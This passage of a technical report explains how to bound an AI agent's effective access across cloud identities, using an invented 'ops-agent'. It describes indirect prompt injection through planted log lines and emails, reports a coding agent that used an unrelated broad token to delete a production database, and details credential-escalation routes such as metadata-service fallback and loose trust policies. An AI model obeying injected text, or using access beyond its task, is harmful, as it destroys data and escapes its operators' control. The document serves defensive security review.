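# Effective access of cloud and machine identities as an upper bound on what an AI agent can do

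## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and credentials that chooses its own actions to complete a task. Some companies run agents inside their own infrastructure to read logs, investigate alerts, propose repairs and change the configuration of live systems. Like other software, an agent gets permission to do this through workload identities, which belong to running software rather than to a person. An agent's effective access is everything it could do with the identities it starts with and any others it could obtain from there. Working this out gives an upper bound, meaning a set that contains everything the agent can do under stated assumptions, and usually much more than it will do.

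An agent's permissions are spread across several systems, each with its own rules, and no single system shows them all. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk to the person who reviews it, but together the four let the agent take combinations of actions that nobody authorised.

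### Why the intended task is a poor guide

An ordinary script's intended task is a fair guide to what it will do. A script that copies a database every night follows a fixed sequence of steps, which anyone can find by reading the code. It may also have permission to delete the database, but if no line of the script deletes anything, it will probably never use that permission.

An agent has no such sequence to read. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent receives a goal, reasons over the text in front of it, selects a tool and its arguments, observes the result, and repeats until it judges the goal met. Each result is added to the text from which the model makes its next choice. What the agent does therefore depends on the model, its instructions and whatever it reads along the way.

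The route can cause serious damage with no attacker involved. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production database. According to founder Jer Crane's account in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent had found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, and Crane did not know it could do anything else. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway, confirms that the token had account-wide scope, the broadest Railway offers, and that the platform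 treated the request like one from any deployment script. Railway recovered the data and now delays such deletions by 48 hours.

The agent deleted a database although nobody had told it to. A reviewer would not have expected this from the agent's task description or the token's purpose, but a list of the token's permissions would have included the deletion.

An outsider can also steer an agent deliberately through indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a code comment, and the agent follows them. Narasimha points out that a log line can be enough on a Kubernetes cluster. An attacker who controls one program on the cluster can make it write the instruction to a log, and the agent that reads the log then acts on the instruction with its own credentials.

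Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, measured how often indirect prompt injection works. In a public competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of late 2025. Every model failed sometimes, from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers had more help than usual because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which harmful action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as a ceiling for single-turn attacks of this kind, not as real-world frequencies. However, successes kept growing roughly in line with attempts. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who can keep trying will succeed on average once in every 200 attempts.

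Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's figures from a test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In a separate test of 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. Anthropic describes another model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on an external benchmark for these attacks. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several model families, reports a higher average success rate of 15% to 20%, depending on how success was judged. The tests use different tasks and attacks, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

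Even if the rate falls close to zero, it measures only how often an agent goes wrong. Someone deciding which permissions to grant also needs to know how much the agent could do when it does. Microsoft lists among the common mistakes relying on prompts, or on the belief that "the agent will only do X", instead of a hard limit on permissions. Michael Scott, security chief at the data company Immuta, similarly says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that agents can find ways to accomplish something that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions. Narasimha assumes the worst case, that after a successful injection the attacker controls every later choice of tool and argument. Computing effective access relies on much the same assumption, since it treats a well-behaved agent and a hijacked one alike. This overstates what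 most agents do in most runs, but the result does not depend on predicting the model's behaviour.

### Identities, credentials and permissions

An identity is the name under which a system recognises whoever is making a request. Scott starts an audit of an agent by asking which identity it operates under, and whether that identity is its own or borrowed from a user.

A credential is a token, key or certificate that lets its holder act as an identity. Many credentials work for anyone who has them. One example is a fixed API key, a secret string that a program sends with its requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) concludes that a service receiving such a key cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised program or from a call triggered by an injected instruction. Railway's platform could not make this distinction when it received the deletion request.

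*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) represents a permission as an operation-resource pair, which is a convenient unit for counting access. Reading objects in a named storage bucket is one pair, and deleting objects in the same bucket is another. A grant is a policy decision that confers one or more permissions. One grant may confer many pairs, and a second policy may take some of them away, so the number of grants is a poor measure of access.

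Four systems supply the identities considered here.

**Amazon Web Services (AWS)** rents out computing power, storage and databases. Software there usually acts through a role, which AWS's *Identity and Access Management* (IAM) defines as an identity with specific permissions that provides temporary credentials. AWS's *How IAM works* explains that AWS refuses every request by default, so a policy has to allow the request. Another kind of policy, the permissions boundary, limits the permissions a role can have but grants none itself.

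**Kubernetes** runs containers, which package a program with what it needs to run, across a group of machines called a cluster. It runs them in pods, each of one or more containers, and divides the cluster into named partitions called namespaces. Its workload identity is the service account. Kubernetes places a service account's credentials inside each pod unless an administrator turns this off, according to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, so an agent in the pod has them from the start. A Kubernetes role is a list of permissions that an administrator binds to an identity, unlike an AWS role, which is itself an identity.

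**GitHub** stores source code in repositories and runs automated jobs, such as tests and deployments, when the code changes. A program can act there as a GitHub App, an identity that an organisation installs and gives access to chosen repositories. The App obtains tokens that expire after one hour. GitHub specifies that these tokens cannot carry permissions the App lacks.

HashiCorp's **Vault** stores secrets: passwords, keys, tokens and anything else that an organisation wants to control tightly. HashiCorp's *What is Vault?* describes how a client logs in, receives a Vault token and can then do whatever the token's policies permit. The policies refer to paths, similar to file paths, and HashiCorp's *Policies* notes that an empty policy permits nothing. Vault can also create secrets on request. HashiCorp's *Database secrets engine* describes how a program can ask Vault for a database login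 and get a new one. Reading from Vault therefore often gives a client a credential for another system, so it is hard to tell from inside Vault how much a Vault permission allows.

### Direct access, effective access and recorded use

Parkinson and colleagues supply the definition on which the rest depends. The effective authority of an agent at a given moment consists of every operation-resource pair that the agent can cause the company's systems to perform, either directly or by way of a credential or a tool server it can reach. Effective access is the same set under a plainer name. (AWS documents use "effective permissions" more narrowly, for the result within AWS.)

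The definition covers everything the agent can *cause*, which includes more than what it can do with credentials it holds. A tool server is a program that offers the agent a set of operations and carries them out on request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which such an intermediary holds the credentials, checks each request against what the agent may do, and runs the matching operation itself. The agent never sees the credentials, so it cannot leak them. But if the agent can get the operation carried out by requesting it, the pair still counts.

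How much a tool server adds to an agent's effective access depends on how strictly the server checks credentials. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that an agent which has authenticated to a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, gains access to every tool on it, with no separate credential check for each. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a user asks a coding assistant connected to GitHub's own MCP server to summarise the open issues of one repository, which takes two read-only tools. If the user has logged in with an older type of personal token carrying the broad "repo" scope, the assistant's effective access covers about 40 tools, 16 of them able to write, in every repository the user can access.

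The definition also applies at a particular moment. A token that lasts an hour adds its pairs for an hour, but if the agent can request a new token at any time, it has those pairs for as long as it can keep doing so.

People who talk about an agent's access may have any of three different sets in mind:

- **Direct access** is the set of pairs allowed to the identities the agent starts with, after each system has applied its own rules.
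- **Effective access** is direct access plus every pair the agent could reach by obtaining further identities. It might read a stored credential, for instance, or use a trust link, a rule by which one system accepts another system's identity and issues its own credential in exchange.
- **Recorded use** is the set of pairs that logs show the agent exercised in a stated period.

Suppose an agent's Vault policy lets it read a login for a customer database. Reading the login is direct access. The login permits queries on the customer table, so those queries are part of the agent's effective access even if it never runs one. If the agent fetched the login and read the customer table on Tuesday, its recorded use for Tuesday contains only those two actions.

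The step from direct to effective access can repeat, because a newly obtained identity may give access to another. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), which tests AI systems on security questions about a real company's AWS accounts, therefore treats reach as transitive and finds it by following links through a graph. Counting only direct access underestimates reach, which the paper considers the more serious error because an asset whose reach looks small gets lower priority for fixing.

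Recorded use can understate what an identity is able to do. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which identities across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. The figure is old and isn't specific to agents, but it suggests that logs may reveal little of an identity's access. If PocketOS used its token only as Crane intended, the logs would have shown only domain changes until the day of the deletion.

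### The example: ops-agent

This report illustrates the method with an invented agent, `ops-agent`. The agent runs in a Kubernetes pod, investigates faults in a company's payments service, and starts with four identities.

| Starting identity | What it is granted | Limit on the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes service account | Get pods, list pods and create deployments in the namespace `payments` | None |
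| AWS role `ops-agent-role` | Get and delete on the bucket `app-logs` | A permissions boundary permits only get |
| GitHub App token | Read and write the repository `infra` | None |
| Vault token | Read `secret/*`; read `database/creds/payments-ro` | No access to `secret/prod/*` |

The "get" permission allows an identity to retrieve the description of one pod by name, and "list" allows it to retrieve the descriptions of all pods. A deployment is a standing instruction to Kubernetes to keep a certain kind of pod running. The bucket `app-logs` is a storage area in AWS for log files, and the repository `infra` holds the code that configures the company's infrastructure. The asterisk in the Vault row covers every path that begins with the text before it, and reading `database/creds/payments-ro` makes Vault issue a read-only login for the payments database.

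We count all the pods in one namespace as a single resource, and likewise all the paths that one Vault pattern covers. By this count, `ops-agent`'s direct access is 8 operation-resource pairs after each system applies its own rules.

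## Listing the credentials an agent holds or can exchange

The example gives `ops-agent` four identities. For a real agent, someone has to find them, and a company's record of what it approved is a poor starting point. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports a mid-2026 survey by the password-manager company 1Password of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms. At about four in ten organisations, agents reached data they had no approval to use. Overall, agents accessed about twice as much data as their companies had approved, and 40% of developers gave agents access that remained active after the task ended.

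These figures are self-reported rather than measured from permissions or logs. 1Password also sells credential management and is building a broker to issue credentials to agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large. But staff can't report access they don't know about, so the figures could also be too low. Waxell's *AI Agents Touch 2x Approved Data* adds that the survey covered only companies with at least 250 employees. The figures aren't reliable enough to show how far access typically exceeds approval, but they are reason enough to build the list from the running system.

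The list of an agent's credentials covers every one the agent could read or get other software to use for it, even if its normal work doesn't need them. Each entry should record the identity the credential belongs to, where the credential is, when it expires, whether the agent can renew it, and which other systems accept it in exchange for a credential of their own.

### Where to look

For an agent in a Kubernetes pod, start of the list is the pod's token files. One token lets the pod call the Kubernetes API. On Amazon EKS, AWS's managed Kubernetes service, there may be another that the pod can exchange for an AWS role's credentials. Setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to false keeps out the Kubernetes token but not the AWS one, which EKS adds separately. If a pod's definition leaves the service account blank, Kubernetes assigns the namespace's default account, so the pod still has an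 identity.

A token's expiry time can understate how long an agent has access. AWS explains that since Kubernetes 1.24 a pod's token lasts an hour by default, but Kubernetes keeps replacing it while the pod runs. Earlier versions stored a non-expiring token for every service account. Administrators can still create non-expiring tokens for software outside the cluster, and any copy of such a token works until someone revokes it.

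Environment variables come next, since many programs receive passwords and API keys that way. AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works* explains that the AWS software development kit (SDK), the library most programs use to call AWS, searches a series of places in a fixed order and stops at the first valid credential. An old access key in an environment variable can therefore take precedence over a newly configured role. The SDK then uses only the old key, but an agent that can run commands can use either, so the list needs to include both, not just the identity the SDK is using.

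The next places to search are scripts, configuration files, attached storage and any code the agent downloads. About a quarter of the developers in the 1Password survey wrote credentials directly into scripts or configuration files. The token that the PocketOS agent used was in a file unrelated to its task. The monitoring company Datadog publishes a free tool, the Managed Kubernetes Auditing Toolkit (MKAT), that searches a Kubernetes cluster's stored configuration for AWS keys. Other kinds of secret need a separate search.

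An agent on a developer's computer may also find the developer's logins. Command-line tools for AWS, GitHub and Vault commonly save a session or token in the home directory, and the same machine may hold SSH keys for servers.

An AWS login on a machine is often a Kubernetes login as well. Datadog Security Labs' *Attacking and securing cloud identities in managed Kubernetes part 1* (2023) shows that the usual configuration file for an EKS cluster holds an instruction to run an AWS command and contains no password. The command uses the developer's AWS login to sign an AWS request for the caller's identity. The cluster forwards the request to AWS, receives the identity, and looks up its Kubernetes groups.

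On clusters that use the older method, a configuration object named `aws-auth`, the lookup table omits the identity that created the cluster, even though that identity is a permanent administrator. Datadog Security Labs advises finding it in the AWS audit log, under the event that created the cluster.

Tool servers need entries too, because operations they carry out for the agent count towards its access. The inventory should record each server's credential and the operations it offers. Suppose a server holds an administrator's login for a database. If it offers the agent only one fixed sales report, it adds just the reads behind that report to the agent's access. If it runs any query the agent sends, it adds everything the login permits.

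### Own, borrowed and shared identities

Two agents with the same tools and instructions can have very different access, depending on whose identity they use.

The simplest case is an identity that only the agent uses. Someone chose its permissions for the agent, and an administrator can remove a permission without breaking another program. Requests logged under that identity came from the agent or from someone who obtained its credential. AWS recommends a dedicated service account and a separate role for each application.

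An agent that uses a person's login can do whatever that login permits, including things the person was given access to for unrelated work. A database administrator and a junior analyst could start the same agent and give it very different access. A reviewer therefore has to work out the agent's access separately for each user, and again whenever a user changes jobs or joins a group. A token with a narrow scope limits the agent to the user's permissions that fall within that scope. If the agent keeps several users' logins at once, it has the combined access of all of them, unless a control outside the agent stops it from using one person's login while working for another.

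A shared role has to permit whatever each program using it needs. If somebody adds permission to delete old backups because a nightly job needs it, an agent that shares the role gets that permission too. Sharing also makes it less reliable to compare the agent's permissions with its recorded use, because the logs may not show which program made a request.

Borrowed and shared identities make actions hard to attribute, and the problem seems to be common. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions* takes its title from the main finding of a January 2026 survey, which drew 228 responses. The security vendor Aembit paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

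Credentials for the same identity, such as a stored key and a mounted token for one AWS role, usually give the same operation-resource pairs, which count once. Both credentials still belong on the list, because revoking one leaves the other working.

### When a pod picks up the role of its host

Kubernetes runs pods on machines called nodes. On EKS, nodes are usually AWS virtual machines, each with an AWS role that it needs to join the cluster and give pods network addresses. Software on a node can request that role's temporary credentials from the instance metadata service, and pods can often do the same.

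An agent running in a pod can end up with the node's AWS role even though nobody assigned it to the agent. When a program in the pod calls AWS without specifying a credential, the SDK looks for stored keys and for a role assigned to the pod. If it finds neither, it gets the node's credentials from the metadata service. This fallback is easy to overlook because the pod's definition doesn't mention the node's role. Assigning the pod its own role changes which credential the SDK picks first, but AWS warns that the pod can still inherit the node's rights.

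According to Datadog Security Labs, the standard permissions of a node role in 2023 included downloading every container image in the account's registries, reading descriptions of its virtual machines, and detaching network interfaces. Those descriptions can include start-up scripts, which often contain passwords. The cluster also recognises the role as a node, so anyone holding the role can request tokens for the service accounts of other pods running on that node.

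AWS's *IAM roles for service accounts* warns that containers with unrestricted metadata access may be able to obtain the roles of other pods on the same node. If the agent's container has this access, the inventory should include those pods' identities. Kubernetes may start the agent's next pod on a different node, so a cautious inventory includes the identities of every pod that could share a node with the agent.

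A reviewer can check the route in four places:

1. The node's `HttpTokens` setting should be `required`. This forces callers to use version 2 of the metadata service, which makes them obtain a session token first.
2. `HttpPutResponseHopLimit` should be 1. It limits how many network steps the reply containing the session token can travel. A pod is normally one step further away than the node, so at 1 the reply does not reach it.
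3. The pod's definition should not contain `hostNetwork: true`. A pod on the node's own network can always reach the metadata service.
4. A network policy may block the metadata address. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* gives this as an alternative to the hop limit.

HashiCorp's *Terraform Enterprise FDO fails to start with EKS version 1.30* shows how to read the two node settings from a worker's launch template data. They are worth reading for each node group because the defaults differ. AWS's *IMDSv2* gives a default hop limit of 2 for machines started from the Amazon Linux 2023 image, so that containers can use the metadata service. For managed node groups with the same operating system, AWS gives a default of 1. AWS's *EKS Auto Mode data plane* also gives a limit of 1 for Auto Mode, where customers can't change the setting on a running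 machine. MKAT can check what the settings suggest by testing the route from inside a cluster.

### From Kubernetes to AWS

Most trust links from Kubernetes and GitHub rely on OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for signed identity tokens. An issuer creates a token containing statements called claims and signs it with a private key. The receiving system checks the signature with the issuer's public key and compares the claims with its own rules. If both checks pass, it issues a credential. The subject claim (`sub`) identifies the workload, and the audience claim (`aud`) identifies the service that should accept the token.

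EKS has two ways of turning a Kubernetes service account into an AWS role. The older one, IAM Roles for Service Accounts (IRSA), works like this:

1. When the pod starts, EKS mounts a token signed with the cluster's private key. The audience is AWS's Security Token Service, and the subject consists of `system:serviceaccount:`, the namespace and the service account's name. EKS also puts the name of an AWS role in the pod's environment variables.
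2. The SDK sends the token to the Security Token Service and requests that role.
3. AWS checks the signature against the public keys that EKS publishes for the cluster. It then compares the claims with the role's trust policy, which sets out who may assume the role.
4. AWS returns temporary credentials for the role.

The role name in the environment variables only determines which role the SDK requests. The same token works for any role whose trust policy accepts its subject, including roles in other AWS accounts. A reviewer has to search the trust policies to find all of these roles. A policy that accepts a whole namespace admits every service account in it. MKAT can do much of this search by comparing service accounts with trust policies and listing which workloads can assume which roles.

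AWS introduced the newer method, EKS Pod Identity, in 2023. The pod gets a token with the audience `pods.eks.amazonaws.com`, and the SDK passes it to a helper program on the node. AWS calls this program an agent, but it is not an AI agent. The helper sends the token to EKS, which finds the role associated with the service account and returns temporary credentials for that role.

Each service account can have only one role through EKS Pod Identity. The role's trust policy allows the EKS service to assume the role and need not list any service account, so a reviewer may not be able to tell from the policy which pods can use the role. The reviewer needs the list of Pod Identity associations in EKS instead.

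### From GitHub to AWS

A GitHub workflow is an automated job defined by a file in a repository. If the job has permission to request an identity token, GitHub signs one for it, and the job sends the token to AWS. AWS checks the signature and the trust policy of the role the job requests, then issues temporary credentials for that role. The GitHub token expires in under five minutes, but the AWS credentials usually last longer.

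An EKS cluster signs tokens only for its own workloads, whereas all github.com customers share one issuer. A valid signature on a GitHub token therefore proves only that some workflow on GitHub requested it, so the trust policy has to check which one.

GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* says that a token's audience defaults to the repository owner's URL, but a workflow can request another value. The usual value for AWS is `sts.amazonaws.com`, and a workflow in any repository can request it. Checking the audience therefore stops AWS from accepting a token intended for another service, but doesn't restrict which repository the token comes from.

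The subject claim contains the organisation and repository, followed by a detail about the job. This is normally the branch or tag. A pull request puts `pull_request` there instead, and a job that uses a GitHub environment, a named deployment target such as production, puts the environment's name there. In the older format, with `ORG` for the organisation, typical conditions admit the following:

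| Subject condition in the trust policy | Workflows that can assume the role |
|---|---|
| None, or `*` | Any workflow in any GitHub repository |
| `repo:ORG/*` | Any workflow in any of the organisation's repositories |
| `repo:ORG/infra:*` | Any workflow in `infra`, whatever the branch, tag, environment or trigger |
| `repo:ORG/infra:ref:refs/heads/main` | Workflows on the `main` branch of `infra`, except pull-request jobs and jobs that use an environment |

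Roles with no subject condition exist in practice. Datadog Security Labs collected more than 500 role names from over 275 AWS accounts by searching public workflow files, then tried to assume each role from a workflow of its own (*No keys attached*, 2023). It succeeded with "a number" of them but gave no count, so the study doesn't show how common the error is.

One of those roles belonged to the UK's Government Digital Service. It could read and change every repository in the account's AWS code storage, including copies of private GitHub repositories. The role's source code put a correct subject condition and the audience condition in two blocks with the same name. Terraform, which generated the AWS policy from this code, kept only the last block and silently dropped the subject condition. The service fixed the role within 26 hours and found no sign of exploitation in its logs. Anyone reviewing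 the source code could easily have missed the fault, so an inventory should use the trust policy as it stands in AWS.

AWS began refusing new roles with this fault in June 2025. According to AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)*, AWS rejects a GitHub trust policy if the subject condition is absent or consists only of wildcards. As described, the check would accept `repo:*`, which still admits every repository. AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* adds that AWS does not check existing roles until somebody edits their trust policy, so older roles still need manual review.

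The acceptable claims also vary between editions. For GitHub, the edition for AWS's European cloud requires the subject, while the edition for AWS's China regions accepts either the subject or `job_workflow_ref`, which identifies a reusable workflow file. A condition on that file alone restricts which workflow runs, but not which repository calls it.

### What changed in 2026

Even a precise subject condition had a weakness, because it relied on names. If a company renamed or deleted its GitHub organisation, someone else could register the old name, create a repository with the old path and get tokens that matched the company's trust policy.

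*Sub:jugation* (Skverer, 2026) reports that 14% of the GitHub user and organisation names trusted by AWS roles had been abandoned and were unregistered, in the cloud environments monitored by Skverer's employer, Astrix. Astrix sells a product that finds roles that trust abandoned names, and its customers may not be typical. The 14% is a share of names rather than roles, and each abandoned name was trusted by more than 12 identities on average.

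Astrix reported the problem to GitHub in February 2025. GitHub (2026) responded by adding permanent numbers for the owner and repository to the subject, as in `repo:octo-org@123456/octo-repo@456789:ref:refs/heads/main`. Repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026 use this format automatically. Other repositories keep the old format unless their owners opt in. The change does not cover GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run themselves.

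GitHub's first design put a hyphen before each number. Names can also contain hyphens, which created a weakness that BoostSecurity Labs' *Sleeper Squats* describes. GitHub switched to `@`, which can't appear in a user or repository name.

The new format should also protect many old trust policies. If someone registers an abandoned name and creates a repository there, its subject now contains numbers and does not match an old exact condition. A repository recreated under an abandoned name before 15 July could still get matching tokens, so those names are worth checking. However, renaming a legitimate repository can break its access to AWS until someone updates the policy. GitHub previews each repository's new subject, which helps a reviewer tell a working trust link from a broken one.

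Since 2 February 2026, AWS trust policies have been able to check claims specific to GitHub and several other issuers, in addition to the standard ones (AWS, 2026). AWS now lists ten such claims for GitHub, including the branch, the environment and the permanent ID numbers of the repository, its owner and the person who started the workflow. It recommends using the ID numbers rather than names, for the same reason that GitHub changed its format. AWS can check these claims only when the workflow assumes the role, so it cannot use them to limit what the workflow does with the role afterwards.

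### Into Vault and out again

Vault can authenticate a Kubernetes service account without storing a password for it. A program sends Vault its service account token and the name of a Vault role, which links certain service accounts to certain Vault policies. Vault passes the token to the Kubernetes cluster, which checks the signature and expiry, confirms that the service account still exists, and returns its name and namespace. If these match the Vault role, Vault issues its own token with the role's policies.

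The program chooses which Vault role to request, so it can use any role that accepts its service account. The inventory should include all of these roles, not just the one in the program's configuration. Vault roles can use wildcards for the service account's name or namespace, which have much the same effect as wildcards in an AWS trust policy.

Administrators can also have Vault check OIDC tokens against the issuer's public keys. GitHub workflows can log in this way, and the `bound_subject` setting then serves the same purpose as the subject condition in AWS. Because Vault doesn't contact the cluster for this check, a Kubernetes token may keep working until it expires, even after someone deletes the pod.

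The links out of Vault work differently, because the other system never receives the agent's identity. Vault issues AWS credentials using its own AWS identity. When a client reads the relevant path, Vault either assumes a preset role and passes on the temporary credentials, or creates a new AWS user with its own keys. AWS checks whether Vault may do this but not who asked Vault, and a trust policy in AWS would show only Vault. To find this link, the reviewer has to start from the paths the agent can read in Vault and look up the AWS role or policy each one uses.

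Vault issues database logins the same way. It holds a privileged login and uses it to run a stored instruction that creates a new user with a random password. The client receives the name and password, and Vault normally removes the user when the agreed period ends. The stored instruction determines what the new user can do, so confirming that `database/creds/payments-ro` gives read-only access, as the path suggests, requires reading that instruction.

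### The inventory for ops-agent

For `ops-agent`, the search finds these credentials:

| Identity | How `ops-agent` gets the credential | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes service account | Token file in the pod | Kubernetes replaces the file |
| AWS role `ops-agent-role` | Exchange through EKS Pod Identity | Automatic while the pod runs |
| GitHub App | A separate service delivers a token for `infra` | Hourly, by that service |
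| Vault identity | Login with the service account token | By logging in again |

The separate service for GitHub keeps the App's private key away from the agent. With the key, `ops-agent` could request tokens for every repository the App can access, not only `infra`.

The nodes require version 2 of the metadata service with a hop limit of 1, and the pod does not use the host's network, so `ops-agent` can't get the node's role from the metadata service. The search finds no other keys in its environment variables or files, and no other Vault role accepts its service account. The list therefore stays at four identities, and direct access stays at 8 operation-resource pairs.

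The inventory also includes possible sources of further credentials. Reading `database/creds/payments-ro` produces a database login, and the paths under `secret/*` may hold credentials for other systems. Because `ops-agent` can write to `infra`, the reviewer lists every AWS role whose trust policy accepts workflows from that repository.

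## Working out what AWS allows one role

The inventory lists one AWS role for `ops-agent`, `ops-agent-role`. The role's own policy allows get and delete on the bucket `app-logs`, but AWS may also check several other policies when deciding a request. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026), which introduces a free tool for mapping access in AWS, reduces the decision to whether a given principal may perform a given action on a given resource in a given request context.

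The principal is the identity making the request. The request context is the other information AWS has about the request, such as the time, the caller's network address, any labels on the role, and whether the caller used multi-factor authentication. A change to any of the four parts can change whether AWS allows the request. The AWS console doesn't list everything a role can do, so a reviewer has to work it out from policies that often belong to different teams.

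### Policies that grant and policies that only limit

A policy consists of statements that allow or deny actions on resources, sometimes under conditions. AWS lists nine types of policy. Six of them decide most requests by a role:

| Policy type | What it applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | A user, group or role | Grants |
| Resource policy | One resource, such as a bucket | Grants access to the principals it names |
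| Permissions boundary | One user or role | Only limits |
| Session policy | One session of a role | Only limits |
| Service control policy (SCP) | Users and roles in an organisation's accounts | Only limits |
| Resource control policy (RCP) | Resources in an organisation's accounts | Only limits |

An account is a separate container for identities and resources, and a company with many accounts can manage them together as an organisation. The remaining three types control sharing between accounts and traffic through private network connections.

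A role can end up with no permissions even if its limiting policy allows many operations. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user, Shirley, whose boundary allows every operation in Amazon's storage, monitoring and virtual-machine services. Her identity policy allows her to create users. No operation is allowed by both policies, so she can do nothing in AWS.

A program that requests temporary credentials for a role can attach a session policy to limit them. The policy is optional, so it reliably limits an agent only if something outside the agent requests the credentials. If the agent can request them itself, it can leave the policy out, so an upper bound on its access should ignore the policy.

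SCPs limit callers, whereas RCPs limit what anyone can do to a resource, including callers from outside the organisation. AWS introduced RCPs in November 2024, according to AWS's *Document history for IAM*, so older guides to policy evaluation omit them. In September 2025, AWS extended SCPs so that their allow statements can name individual resources and set conditions (AWS, 2025), which means a reviewer can no longer assume that an SCP that allows a service allows all of it.

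### The order of evaluation

AWS has two ways of refusing a request. If no statement allows the request, it gets an implicit deny. If a statement denies it, it gets an explicit deny, which no allow can override. AWS (2025) describes the following order for a request within one account:

1. AWS looks for an explicit deny in every policy that applies. A single one ends the evaluation.
2. If RCPs apply to the resource, they must allow the request.
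3. If SCPs apply to the caller, they must allow it too.
4. AWS checks the resource policy, if there is one. For some callers, an allow here is enough to end the evaluation.
5. At least one identity policy must allow the request.
6. If the role has a permissions boundary, the boundary must allow it.
7. If the session has a session policy, that policy must allow it.

When the resource has no policy of its own, step 4 drops out and the order no longer affects the result. A reviewer can then treat each type of policy as a set of operation-resource pairs:

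```
Allowed = (Identity ∩ Boundary ∩ Session ∩ SCP ∩ RCP) − Denied
```

The intersection (∩) keeps only the pairs that appear in every set, and the last step removes any pair with an explicit deny. A missing identity policy counts as an empty set because it grants nothing. A missing boundary, session policy, SCP or RCP counts as the set of all pairs because it sets no limit.

A reviewer has to prepare some of these sets before comparing them. The identity set combines the allows from every identity policy on the role. SCPs can apply at several levels, from the whole organisation down to one account. SpecterOps combines the policies at each level, then keeps only what every level allows. The reviewer also has to expand wildcards such as `s3:*` into lists of actions. A statement that uses `NotAction` to allow access covers every action except those it names.

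The calculation for `ops-agent-role` is short because the role has no session policy, the bucket has no resource policy, the organisation's policies allow both operations, and no statement denies either.

```
Identity = {get app-logs, delete app-logs}
Boundary = {get app-logs}
Allowed  = {get app-logs}
```

The boundary cuts the role from two pairs to one. Nobody has written a statement that denies deletion. The boundary simply doesn't allow it.

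One allowed pair isn't always enough to complete an operation, so counting it as a usable operation can overstate access. Tenable's *Diving Deeply into IAM Policy Evaluation* (2022) gives the example of starting a virtual machine, which AWS checks separately against the machine, its disk image, its network and several other resources, and every check has to succeed. If a policy allows the operation only for a certain machine type, the request fails because a network has no machine type to compare.

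### When a resource policy grants access by itself

Within one account, a request normally succeeds if either the identity policy or the resource policy allows it, as AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* explains. A role can therefore have access to a storage bucket that none of its own policies mention. SpecterOps lists virtual machines and EKS among the services that check only identity policies, but storage buckets can have resource policies, and so can Lambda functions, which are small programs that AWS runs on request.

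A resource policy can also override the implicit deny from a boundary, depending on which principal the policy names. When a program has assumed a role, its requests come from a session that has its own name, not from the role itself.

Tenable describes a model that two AWS employees presented in 2022. It arranges the checks in a chain from the account to the role, then the boundary, then the session. When a resource policy names one point in the chain, AWS needs allows only from the checks that come after it:

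| Whom the resource policy names | Must an identity policy allow the request? | Must the boundary and session policy allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| The account | Yes | Yes |
| The role | No | Yes |
| The role's session | No | No |
| Everyone (`*`), perhaps with a condition that names the role | No | No |

SCPs, RCPs and explicit denies still apply in every row. If `ResourceRole` is the set of pairs that resource policies grant to the role, and `ResourceSession` the set they grant to its session or to everyone, the formula for one account becomes:

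```
Allowed = ((((Identity ∪ ResourceRole) ∩ Boundary ∩ Session)
          ∪ ResourceSession) ∩ SCP ∩ RCP) − Denied
```

The symbol ∪ combines two sets. A resource policy that names only the account adds nothing to this formula, because the role still needs its own identity policy.

If a bucket policy on `app-logs` allowed the session of `ops-agent-role` to delete objects, the agent could delete them again, even though nobody had changed its role or permissions boundary. If the policy named the role instead, the boundary would still prevent deletion. Naming one session may not narrow access much, because a program that assumes a role directly can usually choose the session's name.

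An explicit deny in the boundary would close this gap. AWS gives the example of a user called Nikhil, whose boundary explicitly denies access to a logs bucket and doesn't mention Secrets Manager, Amazon's service for storing passwords and keys. A bucket policy that names him can't give him access to the logs, but a resource policy on a secret can let him read the secret. A resource policy can get past the boundary's implicit deny for a user by naming that user, but for a role it has to name the session or everyone.

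Conditions in resource policies can also be weaker than they look. Tenable describes a bucket policy that grants write access to everyone, with a condition that appears to limit it to one role. The condition uses `ForAllValues`, an operator that counts a condition as met when the value is missing. An anonymous caller has no role name, so anyone on the internet can write to the bucket.

### Other accounts, other roles and encryption keys

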